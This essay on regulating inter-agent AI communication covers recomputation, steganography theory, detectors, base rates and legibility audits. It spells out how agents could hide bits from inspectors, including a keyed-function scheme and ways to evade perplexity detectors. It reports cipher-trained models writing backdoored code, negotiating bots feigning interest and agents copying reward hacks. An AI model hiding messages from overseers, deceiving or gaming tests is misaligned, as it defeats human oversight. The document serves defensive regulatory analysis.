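All of these methods test whether the sender ran the model as declared, not what the model learned in training. Suppose training taught the buying agent to write "has confirmed Thursday delivery" whenever its input mentions an audit, and the other sentence otherwise. The verifier runs the same weights on the same input and gets the same sentence, so the check passes even though the scheduling agent has learned about the audit.

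Rinberg and colleagues concede in a footnote that their scheme offers no defense when a model's intended behavior is to reveal its weights. *TrojanStego* (2025) reports that models can be fine-tuned to leak secrets from their input through ordinary-looking text. The model that marked loan applicants' nationality in the paraphrasing experiment would also pass the check, because the re-run would use the same fine-tuned weights. Exact arithmetic wouldn't help, since the correct output includes the hidden message.

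Instructions can have the same effect as training. If the agent's private notes contain "use the second sentence if there is an audit", re-running the model with those notes will reproduce the result. An inspector can at least read the notes, which the verifier needs anyway, whereas a habit stored in the weights leaves no written instruction to find.

This limitation is serious for a legibility requirement because much of the worry about agents is that the models themselves might coordinate, whereas the 2025 study was about an attacker who takes over the software around an honest model. Paraphrasing can remove a trained code that depends on wording, so paraphrasing and recomputation partly cover each other's gaps. Recomputation also ties a company's traffic to one known set of weights, so an inspector who tests that model for hidden codes knows that the agents in use run on that same model.

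### Who can run it

The verifier needs the model's full input, which for an agent means its instructions, stored memories, tool results, earlier messages and any private reasoning. If any of this is missing, an honest sender can look dishonest. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public providers of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the providers that differed most from the reference were using an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the gap. Many services also use a small model to draft tokens for a larger one, and neither 2025 paper tested its method with this setup.

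Only the developer of a closed model can normally do the recomputation, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. A regulator would have to rely on the developer's own verifier or get legal access to the weights and logs. A cryptographic proof could eventually replace that access. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built a system that lets an operator commit to a set of weights and then prove that those weights produced a particular reply from a particular prompt and seed. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters would cost a few cents but took 92.5 seconds, more than 40 times as long as computing them.

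The operator also has to run a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In one test, this version and the ordinary one had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. About 20,000 proofs would together reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg intends the system for open-weight models. Solberg describes another system, Anthropic's FlashProve, that keeps the weights secret but doesn't check the random choice of tokens, which is where a tampered server would hide information.

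Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduced the work by proving only parts of a computation. Their verifier checked a proof for a 70-billion-parameter model in 46 seconds without access to the weights. But the proof covered only five of 163 parts, and a single false part in the middle of the computation had less than a 2% chance of being selected.

Open-weight models are easier to re-run because a regulator can download the same files. The operator still has to supply the seeds and full inputs and disclose any private fine-tuning, since that creates weights nobody else has. But someone running agents on their own machines could keep no records.

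Checking is harder when the agents have different owners. To check the freight company's agent, the buyer would need its instructions, which may include the lowest price it will accept. Solberg's proofs don't solve this, because the verifier sees the prompt. Each company could instead let an independent verifier check its agent and tell the other company only the result. The verifier would need both companies' inputs and, for closed models, the weights or the developers' cooperation.

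## What detection can and cannot prove

An inspector who lacks the model, its full input and the seed can't re-run the model, but can still check the messages for signs that a sender chose its words to carry hidden information. How well such a test can work depends on how closely the sender imitates honest traffic.

### When no test beats guessing

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed the standard measure of how well a sender hides. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an honest sender writes message x, and P_S(x) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. The divergence between the two, in bits, is

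D(P_C‖P_S) = the sum over all messages x of P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x))

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Cachin's definition calls the hiding perfectly secure in that case.

Suppose an honest buying agent writes each of the two Thursday sentences half the time. A dishonest agent that encrypts its secret first also writes each half the time, because encrypted bits look like coin flips, so the divergence is zero. If the honest agent writes one sentence 90% of the time and the dishonest agent still writes each half the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits.

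A detector turns each message into an alarm or no alarm, and that step can't increase the divergence. If α is the detector's false positive rate and δ is the share of coded messages it catches, then

α log₂ (α/δ) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α)/(1 − δ)) ≤ D(P_C‖P_S)

With a divergence of 0.53 bits, a detector that catches half of the coded messages must also flag at least 10% of the honest ones. An inspector can reach that limit by flagging every use of the rarer sentence. With a divergence of zero, a detector must flag coded and honest messages at the same rate. If it catches 30% of coded messages, it also flags 30% of honest ones, and the inspector could do as well by flagging messages at random.

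A sender that knows the honest probabilities exactly can reach zero by using encrypted secret bits, instead of random numbers, to choose its words. Most research on steganography concerns photographs, and *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) notes that nobody knows the statistics of digital media perfectly, so practical schemes for hiding messages in them are imperfect. Messages hidden in a language model's text are harder for an inspector to detect, because the software that runs the model already has the honest probabilities. Anwar and colleagues judge that modern generative models make it increasingly practical to imitate honest output in this way.

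This doesn't contradict the results on re-running a model, because the divergence is zero only for an inspector that lacks the seed.

### The theorem of Hopper, Langford and von Ahn

Perfect security is a strict standard, and a sender can manage with less. It only needs to defeat inspectors with a realistic amount of computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, showed how a sender could do this with very little knowledge of its channel. Applied to the buying agent, their simplest method works as follows:

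1. The two agents share a secret key and keep count of their messages.
2. A keyed function assigns 0 or 1 to every possible message. The assignment changes with the count, and without the key it looks random.
3. To send a 1, the buying agent drafts an ordinary report. If the function gives 1, it sends the draft. Otherwise it writes a second draft and sends that one, whatever its value.
4. The scheduling agent applies the same function to what it receives and reads off the bit.

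The second draft is sometimes wrong too, so up to three-eighths of the bits can arrive flipped, and the agents need an error-correcting code.

The proof assumes that the inspector can collect as many honest messages as it likes and even choose the secret texts that the sender hides. The inspector then has to tell coded messages from honest ones. Hopper and colleagues proved that any inspector that could do this efficiently could also tell the keyed function from a truly random one, which the function is built to prevent. They concluded that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions do. Modern encryption depends on these functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A regulator therefore can't expect a general-purpose detector that works on text alone, unless much of cryptography turns out to be broken.

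The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the agents must already share the key. Second, every block of text must have more than 1 bit of min-entropy, which means that every possible version of it has a probability below one half. An agent that writes the same Thursday sentence 90% of the time would have to combine seven such messages into one block to meet this requirement. Third, the sender must be able to draw independent samples of what an honest sender would write next, and to go back and draw again. Hopper and colleagues called this source of samples "the weakest point of all our constructions", because a person asked for two independent drafts of one letter can't really supply them. A language model can, so this assumption fits AI agents rather well, though it looked doubtful in 2002.

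The theorem doesn't establish whether agents do this or would think of it. The method is slow. It sends one bit per block before error correction, so sending a 128-bit key would take more than 128 blocks. It also needs a program that holds the key, evaluates the function and discards drafts. The proof assumes that the inspector sees only the messages, so it doesn't cover an auditor that can search the sender's machine and might find the key, the program or records of the rejected drafts.

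### Why a long record favors the inspector

Many senders will hide imperfectly, because they don't know exactly how an honest agent would write or because their code is crude. They become easier to detect as an inspector collects more of their messages. Suppose an agent should use the rarer Thursday sentence 10% of the time but uses it 50% of the time. An inspector can learn little from one message. Over 20 messages, flagging any agent that uses the rarer sentence at least six times would catch 98% of such senders and wrongly flag 1.1% of honest ones. Over 50 messages, a threshold of 15 would catch 99.9% of such senders and wrongly flag fewer than one honest sender in 10,000.

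A careful sender can respond by hiding less in each message, but a long enough record can still expose the hiding. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, sets out the square-root law, which says that the amount a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the space available. In the simplest version, the sender hides m bits among n random ones. If m grows faster than √n, an inspector can eventually build a detector as accurate as they like, but if m grows more slowly, every detector eventually becomes useless. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example that a sender with four times as much text can hide only twice as much at the same risk.

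The law follows from the way chance variation averages out over many messages. Suppose an inspector has a weak detector that scores each message, and half of all honest messages score above zero. Out of 10,000 honest messages, about 5,000 should score above zero, give or take 50. Now suppose a sender hides information in 427 of those messages, and all of them score above zero. About half would have done so anyway, so the expected count rises by about 213. An honest sender would exceed that level by luck only about once in 100,000 times. With a million messages, the count varies by about 500, so the sender could use 4,270 at the same risk of detection, which is only ten times as many in a hundred times the traffic.

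This way of counting is the simplest of several that Ker analyzed for photographs in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*. It ignores how high a score is, so a sender does best against it by filling a few messages completely. An inspector can remove that advantage by averaging the scores. Ker also argued that a single photograph almost never contains enough evidence for a false positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000, unless the hiding method is deeply flawed. A 300-token message probably doesn't contain enough either.

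The square root law depends on its assumptions. Filler, Ker and Fridrich proved it in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) for sources in which each symbol depends on the one before, but ordinary language has much longer dependencies. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because researchers disagree about which hiding methods are realistic, and under some models the amount that can be hidden safely grows in proportion to the length of the text. The same is true whenever hiding is perfect. According to Ker, to hide even the square-root amount, the sender needs a shared key at least proportional in length to the hidden message.

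For agents, the law matters most when a sender has a lot of hidden data to send. Smuggling out a model's weights takes millions of messages, and a sender that spread them thinly enough to avoid detection would probably never finish. But two agents that need to pass only a single "wait" in a year leave no evidence that builds up over time. The inspector also has to know which messages came from the same sender, so an agent that can change its identity can keep the record for each identity short.

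### Looking for surprising text

The simplest detectors look for text that an ordinary sender would be unlikely to write. Rinberg and colleagues describe two. One searches for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of digits, and a sender can defeat it by turning the digits into words. The other uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. An inspector trains a model on innocent traffic and flags any message with unusually high perplexity. That should catch an agent that pastes encrypted data into its reports, but Rinberg and colleagues think a capable sender could easily evade this detector by changing only words that have several likely alternatives.

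Shportko argues that hiding always leaves a mark of this kind. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. If a sender rewrites an innocent text M₁ as M₂ to hide a message P, and keeps the meaning, Shportko's theorem states that

K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length of the two texts and the last term is a small correction. The coded text should therefore be more complex than the original by about the size of the secret. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Shportko uses a perplexity-based score in its place.

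The theorem is weaker than it looks. It counts two texts as having the same meaning only if a description of that meaning, plus a fixed number of extra bits, is enough to rebuild either one. The proof also assumes that a reader can recover this description from the coded text. If a reader can recover it from the original too, they could go from the original to the meaning, then to the coded text, and then to the secret. The original would then reveal almost the whole secret, but the proof assumes that it reveals nothing about it. Both can be true only if the secret is very small. The difficulty is that honest text already contains arbitrary choices between equally good words. Perfect hiding works by replacing those choices with secret ones, which leaves the text no more complex than before.

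An imperfectly hidden message may still raise the score, and Shportko tested this with a deliberately visible code. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote passages of one to six sentences from *The Three-Body Problem*, a science fiction novel, so that each sentence encoded 3 bits by suggesting one of eight colors. To suggest red, for example, it changed "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort". Another model identified the right color 95.7% of the time. Shportko then had a model paraphrase the 300 coded passages and scored the coded passages and their paraphrases with Binoculars, a tool for detecting machine-written text. Binoculars divides a text's log-perplexity under one model by a cross-perplexity computed from that model and its instruction-tuned version.

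| | Coded passages | The same passages, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.649 | 1.338 |
| Standard deviation | 1.230 | 0.728 |
| Lowest score | 0.443 | 0.380 |
| Highest score | 14.649 | 5.595 |

If coding made no difference on average, a gap this large between the averages would appear less than once in a million such experiments (p = 5.7 × 10⁻⁷).

### Why a difference between groups doesn't convict a message

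The p-value measures how strong Shportko's evidence is that the averages differ, not how likely any one passage is to contain a code. Averages become more precise as a sample grows, so with enough passages even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. The score changed by 0.31 on average between the two versions of a passage, but the standard deviation of that change was about 1.05. With 30 pairs instead of 300, the same figures would not have been significant, even though the individual passages would have been no different.

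The two groups' scores overlap heavily. The coded version scored higher in 63.3% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. An inspector would normally do worse than 63.3%, because it sees only one version of a message and can't compare the two.

Shportko doesn't report a false positive rate, but the published figures limit how well the score could work. A threshold that flagged none of the 300 paraphrased passages would have to be above 5.595. Given the average and spread of the coded scores, at most about 9% of the coded passages can have scored above that. Flagging none of 300 passages would also show only that the false positive rate is probably below 1%, which is far from 1 in 100,000.

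The comparison group is also a problem because it consists of paraphrased coded passages instead of innocent ones. The decoder still identified the color in 54.8% of their sentences, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, so many of the supposedly clean passages still carried hidden information. Paraphrasing may also lower the score for reasons unrelated to the code, since a model's rewording tends to be predictable.

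Cruder codes are easier to detect. Shportko cites an earlier test of acrostics, which spell out a secret in first letters, where the average scores for texts with and without acrostics were 2.23 standard deviations apart. Even so, if both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the texts without acrostics would catch only about a fifth of those with them.

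Inspectors can also ask a language model whether a text looks suspicious. Anwar and colleagues object that a good code looks normal and that odd text can have innocent causes. They quote reasoning from OpenAI's o3 whose strange wording might be a code or just a quirk left by training. Both this method and perplexity need a sample of innocent text for comparison. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting one from models' reasoning is circular, because the inspector would already have to know which texts contain codes.

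### Does the receiver gain more than an outsider?

Anwar and colleagues propose examining how much a message helps its reader. A hidden message is useful only if the receiver can act on it, so an agent that knows the code should gain more from the text than an equally capable agent that doesn't. The inspector picks a question with a known answer and puts it to two models, the receiver and a trusted outsider they call the sentinel. Each answers once without the message and once with it.

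Let I_rec be the receiver's improvement and I_sen the sentinel's. The "steganographic gap" is

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

and dividing by I_rec gives a normalized gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, with a maximum of 1. Suppose the inspector suspects that the buying agent is leaking news of an audit. Asked whether an audit is under way, the scheduling agent is right 50% of the time without the supplier report and 90% of the time with it. The sentinel goes from 50% to 55%. The gap is 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points, and the normalized gap is 0.875, so the sentinel could use only an eighth of what the receiver got from the message.

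The measure can detect small secrets, which give statistical tests the most trouble, because a single well-chosen bit can produce a large gap. It can also detect perfectly secure hiding, because it doesn't depend on the text looking unusual. In principle, it covers the cases where perplexity fails.

The tests used codes that the researchers had planted. In one, they scrambled some words of the reasoning with Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The sentinel got the scrambled version and the receiver got the plain one. When both were the same model, the gap rose smoothly from 0 with no scrambling to 1 with complete scrambling. Another test used the coin-flipping models and their code words. The normalized gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that could decode none of the words and 0.29 for one that could decode half of them.

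A third test was closer to real misuse. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs containing a backdoor, then asked other models to find the secret input that opened it. The gap grew as GPT-4.1 received more training in the cipher. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is newer. Related models may have similar patterns that help them decode one another's ciphers, or GPT-5 may have stricter guardrails.

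They also tried a case where the gap should be zero, training a small model to signal nationality in loan summaries through a positive or negative tone. Both this model and an untrained sentinel predicted the loan decision from the summaries with 88% accuracy. The measure therefore detected no steganography, which is reasonable for a test of secret codes, since any capable reader could pick up the tone. But a regulator concerned about what agents convey to each other might still object to those summaries, and would need a different test to catch them.

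Anwar and colleagues give three conditions for using the measure. The inspector must be able to capture the message and replay it to both models, judge their responses somewhere safe, and see the message's effect during the test. An agent that receives the message "wait until March" would pass a test in February because it would still be behaving normally.

The choice of question matters even more. When Anwar and colleagues encoded mathematical reasoning in Rot13 but left the digits alone, the sentinel could still work out the answers, so the gap was close to zero. The gap for the same text was large when the question was whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated. Similarly, an inspector that checks only for hidden messages about audits will miss hidden messages about prices. They suggest a set of questions based on known threats, which helps only with threats that somebody has thought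 of.

A receiver that realizes it is being tested can also answer badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than it sounds, because a receiver that ignored the message completely would look suspicious, and one trying to match the sentinel's performance would have to guess how capable the sentinel is. They recommend keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels.

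False positives matter just as much to an accused company. A positive gap shows that the message contained something the sentinel couldn't use, but it doesn't show that anyone hid it. The sentinel may be the weaker model, which inspectors can check by trying stronger ones. The receiver may also have information the sentinel lacks. If the buying agent writes "same terms as the Rotterdam order", only an agent with a record of that order can tell what the terms are, so the gap would be large even though nobody had concealed anything. To rule this out, the inspector would have to give the sentinel the receiver's files and history.

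Anwar and colleagues don't report a false positive rate on ordinary traffic. In all their tests, one model communicated with itself through its own reasoning. They regard the extension to two agents as trivial, and it is mathematically, but in practice the inspector needs a set of questions with known answers and a working copy of the receiver, which may belong to another company. The measure is therefore better suited to investigating a suspected pair of agents than to monitoring all agents.

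### A hundred guilty messages among ten million

Suppose a regulator somehow had a detector much better than any of these. It catches 90% of messages with hidden information and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. Agents under its supervision send 10 million messages a day, of which 100 are guilty. The detector catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000 innocent messages. The chance that a flagged message is guilty is

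90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

or about 1 in 112. The detector is wrong about only one innocent message in a thousand, but there are 100,000 times as many innocent messages as guilty ones, so almost all of its alarms are false.

The false positive rate would have to fall a long way before an alarm meant much by itself:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
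| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 99% |

Demonstrating such a low false-alarm rate is also hard. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in a million, a regulator would have to run the detector on about 3 million messages known to be innocent without any alarms. It would have to repeat the test whenever agents took on new kinds of work or moved to a new model, because either change could alter what innocent messages look like.

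The number of messages that break the rule in this example is invented, and nobody knows the real number. If only one message in 10 million broke the rule, the same detector would produce roughly 11,000 false alarms for each correct one. A regulator can't calculate how likely an alarm is to be correct without some estimate of how common violations are, and the detector's own alarms are a poor basis for that estimate when nearly all of them are false.

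Grouping the alarms by sender helps if a few senders account for most of the guilty messages. Suppose the 10 million messages come from 10,000 pairs of agents that send 1,000 each. An honest pair sets off about one false alarm a day. If one pair sent all 100 guilty messages, it would set off about 91 alarms and stand out that day. If 100 pairs sent one each, they would average 1.9 alarms a day, and many honest pairs would have as many. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to wait for the guilty pairs to send more guilty messages.

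A second test also helps if it makes different mistakes. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of guilt by 900, from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 111. An alarm from a second, independent test of the same quality would multiply them by 900 again, to roughly 8 to 1 in favor of guilt. Anwar and colleagues suggest a similar sequence, starting with statistical screening that takes little compute and then using their own measure for closer study. But tests are rarely independent. Both might wrongly flag a message full of trade jargon, because a general language model predicts it badly and an outside model can't make use of it.

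### What an alarm can justify

In most civil cases, the side bringing a claim has to show that it is more likely than not to be true. An alarm with a 0.9% chance of being correct falls far short of that standard, and even with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 it would fall slightly short. Criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard. If a law fined companies whenever a detector flagged a message, most of the fines would be for messages that broke no rule. Companies whose agents write about unusual subjects or send the most messages would be most at risk.

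A lack of alarms doesn't prove much either. A sender that hides messages perfectly sets off the detector no more often than an honest one, so a regulator can't use a clean record to tell them apart. A company shouldn't be able to satisfy a legibility requirement just by showing that its traffic passed a statistical test.

The same detector would be very useful for deciding which messages to examine. If auditors examined 100 messages a day at random, they could expect to reach a guilty one about once in three years. If they instead examined 100 flagged messages a day, they could expect to reach almost one a day. They don't need to follow up every alarm. Checking 10,000 alarms a day at 15 minutes each would take more than 300 people working full time.

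The audit can then produce the evidence that the alarm lacks. Auditors with the necessary legal access can re-run the model, test the receiver against a sentinel, or search the sender's files for a key. These checks are too expensive or intrusive for all traffic, but feasible for a few hundred messages. The alarm would only justify the audit, and any penalty would depend on what the auditors found.

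Even that use needs limits, because more than 99% of these audits would find nothing, and each would expose a company's prompts and perhaps its customers' data to an outsider. Legislators might, for example, let auditors check one message's seed after a weak alarm, but require repeated alarms from the same pair of agents before allowing a search of the agents' whole memory.

Regulators would also have to decide how much to disclose about the detector. They would have good reason to keep the details secret, because a sender with a copy could redraft each message until it passed. But a company facing a penalty would, with equally good reason, demand to examine the method used to accuse it. If the detector only selects messages for audit, the regulator can probably keep it secret, because the case against the company will depend on the seed, the files and the re-run, which both sides can examine.

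## Readable messages that people still cannot understand

An inspector could rule out vectors, encryption and hidden messages and still not know what two agents had agreed. Suppose one firm delivers late on three Thursdays, and the buying and scheduling agents start calling any supplier that needs a backup a "Thursday supplier". They don't mean to deceive anyone, and an employee who had followed the messages from the start would understand the phrase. But an inspector who opened the log months later would probably think it referred to delivery days.

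### How words get private meanings

Agents can develop a convention like this if they remember earlier exchanges and gain something by agreeing. Researchers study the process with the naming game, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a version with 24 language-model agents. Each round pairs agents at random, and each agent picks a name from a pool of ten. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents are more likely to reuse a name that happens to succeed a few times, so a group can settle on one without a leader. The winning name varies between runs, although groups lean toward particular names even when individual agents show no such preference. An inspector therefore can't determine which words a group will use by testing one agent alone.

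Messages that people cannot understand may still consist of ordinary English words. Baronchelli describes a guessing game in which populations of ten agents had to refer to six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen models called them "red", "green" and so on, though nobody had given them any information about color. The researchers then repeated the game with 20 new populations. Over the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same population chose matching words for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different populations. Because the objects had no features, the researchers matched them across populations in whichever way made agreement highest.

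Someone who had learned one population's vocabulary would therefore have found that another population used the same word only about one time in six. Even within a population, agents disagreed more than a third of the time, so an accurate dictionary would have needed to list competing uses.

The game was built to produce conventions. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they also form without one, by tracking newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Agents coined many names in all of these settings, but few became shared. Adoption rose with exposure and was highest near the agent that had coined the name. In the towns and on Moltbook, shorter names spread more.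 The names that spread across a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals. Agents in one town also coined a burst of new names after trying to write outside their simulation, when an overseer would particularly want to follow the conversation.

Agents in one town said "clean null" when a proper test of a claim had turned up no effect. One of them later built a grading tool with CLEAN_NULL as a possible result. A scientist would recognize "null" and could easily assume that was enough, but as Baronchelli points out, understanding the result also requires knowing what counted as a proper test in that tool. Names of this kind can also work as commands. Once a town had voted to register a tool, any agent could call it by name. Agents built 50 such tools, and 29 of them were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents.

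Some of the strange language may mean nothing. According to SmarterArticles, Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, compared the town transcripts to *Finnegans Wake*. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) notes that some messages used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. An inspector could spend a long time trying to interpret such a phrase. The same article notes that each town ran only once and that nobody has shown that the agents were deliberately hiding their conversations.

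### Facebook's negotiating bots

Agents can also move away from ordinary language during training. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Facebook researchers Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained bots to negotiate over books, hats and balls that each bot valued differently. They first had the bots imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then used reinforcement learning to reward a bot for the value of the items it won. When they updated both bots this way, the language diverged from human language. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, gives the example of "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest.

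Kahn explains that the researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, although newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. Lewis and colleagues updated only one bot and kept its partner fixed as a model of human negotiators, so a private shorthand would have gained the learner nothing. They also gave the learner one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

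This worked fairly well. The learner's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and some of that rise may reflect a different bargaining strategy. People who negotiated with the bots had been told their partner was human, and few seemed to realize it was not. A regulator could reasonably ask developers who train agents together to take similar precautions.

But the fix applies to training, while agents in the naming game settle on words through their memory of recent rounds. A company could follow Facebook's method exactly and still find its agents talking about Thursday suppliers a month after deploying them. The nearest equivalent for working agents might be to clear their memories periodically or add a newcomer that asks what unfamiliar terms mean. Either would sacrifice some of the shorthand's efficiency.

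### Legible to whom

A statute that required "human-legible" messages without saying who must be able to read them would leave that decision to a court. If any adult had to be able to follow them, two freight agents could not write "FOB Rotterdam", a standard shipping term, without explaining it. If only the system's own engineers had to follow them, almost anything would pass, and outsiders would have to take the engineers' word for it. A more useful standard would be whether a competent person in the same trade, who has never worked with these particular agents, could follow the messages.

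The law would also need to limit how much that person has to learn first, because people can learn any code given enough time, even one made of numbers. A rule might allow a day of training for ordinary commercial messages and longer for specialized research, which a new human colleague would also need longer to understand.

Companies will want to supply a glossary, and they should probably be allowed to. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) shows one way to keep it current. In the paper's experiment, a sender had to describe objects to a receiver using only a few permitted symbols. In one version, the sender kept a codebook with ten numbered slots, and with each message it could add an entry, edit one or leave the codebook unchanged. If working agents kept a similar dated record, an inspector could look up what a term meant on the day an agent used it.

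A glossary also needs limits, because with a large enough one, a company could define every sentence to mean something else and call the result legible. Entries can be wrong, since an agent may define a word differently from how other agents use it. The entry for CLEAN_NULL would be of little use without the grading tool's code.

One glossary is unlikely to serve every group of agents. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, compared the vocabularies of 42 Moltbook forums and found that the average difference between two forums grew by 34% over about four months. Established agents hardly changed how they wrote. Newcomers joined forums where their language already fitted, and agents that fitted stayed active longer. A team's vocabulary could therefore change just because a company replaced some of its agents. The study counted which words appeared, so part of the difference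 may reflect what the forums discussed. It also doesn't show that the same word meant different things in different forums.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) proposes a more demanding standard called interoperability, under which a person can take an agent's place when needed. The person would have to both read the other agents' messages and write messages those agents understood. This would suit work that people may have to take over in an emergency. It is stricter than necessary for most office work, where people could just stop the agents and start again.

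### Testing legibility with a panel

A regulator needs some way to find out whether readers understand a message, and asking them isn't enough, because the reader of "clean null" may be confident and wrong. A better check is whether the message helps them predict what the receiving agent does next. An audit could work like this:

1. The auditor picks stored messages at random from those that came just before a consequential action, such as an order or a change to the schedule.
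2. For each message, the auditor lists four actions the receiver could plausibly have taken, including the one it took.
3. One panel sees the receiver's task and the four actions, and guesses.
4. Another panel also sees the message, the glossary and the earlier messages in the same exchange.
5. The company re-runs the receiver several times from the same point, to show how consistently it chooses the same action.

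Suppose the panel without the message is right 40% of the time, the panel with it is right 75% of the time, and the receiver repeats its own choice 90% of the time. The message could have helped readers by up to 50 points and did help them by 35, so they got 70% of the available benefit. In general, the score is

(R₁ − R₀) / (C − R₀)

where R₀ and R₁ are the panels' success rates without and with the message, and C is the receiver's consistency. The comparison resembles the steganographic gap, with trained people in place of the sentinel model.

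Without R₀ in the formula, a company whose agents did the same thing every day would pass, however obscure their messages were. Without C, a company would fail for having an erratic agent, even if the agent's messages were clear. The pass mark is harder to choose. Regulators could set it by running the same test on messages between human employees who do similar work, since nobody expects an outsider to follow those perfectly.

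An audit of 400 messages would measure a 75% success rate with a margin of error of about four percentage points. If three people each spend five minutes on every message, the audit takes 100 hours of reading. A regulator couldn't do this for every company every month, but it could audit the largest operators once a year and any company after an incident.

### What the panel would miss

The panel would rarely see an unusual phrase. If a phrase appears in one message in 10,000, a random sample of 400 has about a 4% chance of including it. The auditor could add messages that contain newly coined terms, which software can find by searching for words that several agents use but that aren't in a dictionary. This search would find RESETWATCH, the name coined on the Hugging Face message board, but would miss "red" because dictionaries list it. Because few coined names spread, the list of new terms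 might be short enough for a person to review. Where the work allows a controlled vocabulary, using one would shorten the list further.

Some phrases affect behavior without prompting any particular action. Agents in the simulated town used the warning "The ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times. The phrase might not help a panel predict an agent's next action, even if it made every agent in the town more cautious over a month. Auditors could instead ask readers to predict a week of behavior, but so many other things would affect the outcome that the score would be much less informative.

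The test also can't detect a hidden message whose effect lies outside the four actions. Readers of either Thursday sentence would correctly predict that the scheduling agent will book a delivery slot. The panel's score would be the same even if the choice of sentence also signaled the agent to stop cooperating with an audit.

Finally, people can predict the effect of a lie. Lewis and colleagues found that their bots sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, so they could give it up later as a concession. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and the training that kept their English readable did not prevent it. A panel that read such a message could easily predict that the other side would offer something in return, so the message would pass.

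### More messages than people can read

The unsanctioned message board of July 2026 held more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 OpenAI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had to rely on "often-unreliable AI agents" for much of its analysis. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 15 weeks of full-time work to read 70,000 messages once. To read the 10 million messages a day in the earlier detection example, a regulator would need more than 10,000 people.

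Expert readers also made mistakes. The investigators at first thought PHASEONE was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They had unusually good access, including more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning, and they spent about $400,000 in computing credits. A government inspector with a sample of messages and no transcripts would probably have taken longer to notice the error, or missed it entirely.

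AI models will have to do most of the reading, and a legibility requirement should specify what that reading involves. If a model only sorts messages that people can understand, people can check its work on a sample. But if people can understand only the model's summary, the company is in much the same position as one that sends vectors and files a translation. The panel should therefore read the original messages, even when the company relies on summaries for everyday monitoring.

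### Cheating in plain view

Clear messages can spread bad conduct as easily as good. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents could open a shared record showing the code each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Nothing in the record was encrypted or obscure.

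When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The models varied a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

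Legibility helped with detection: an AI reviewer that read the code approved only one cheat out of 172. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though that cheat was nearly always labeled as rejected. This gives regulators a reason to inspect messages before delivery, at least where one agent's bad example could reach many others. An inspector who reads the log the next morning can identify the cheat, but the other agents will already have read it.

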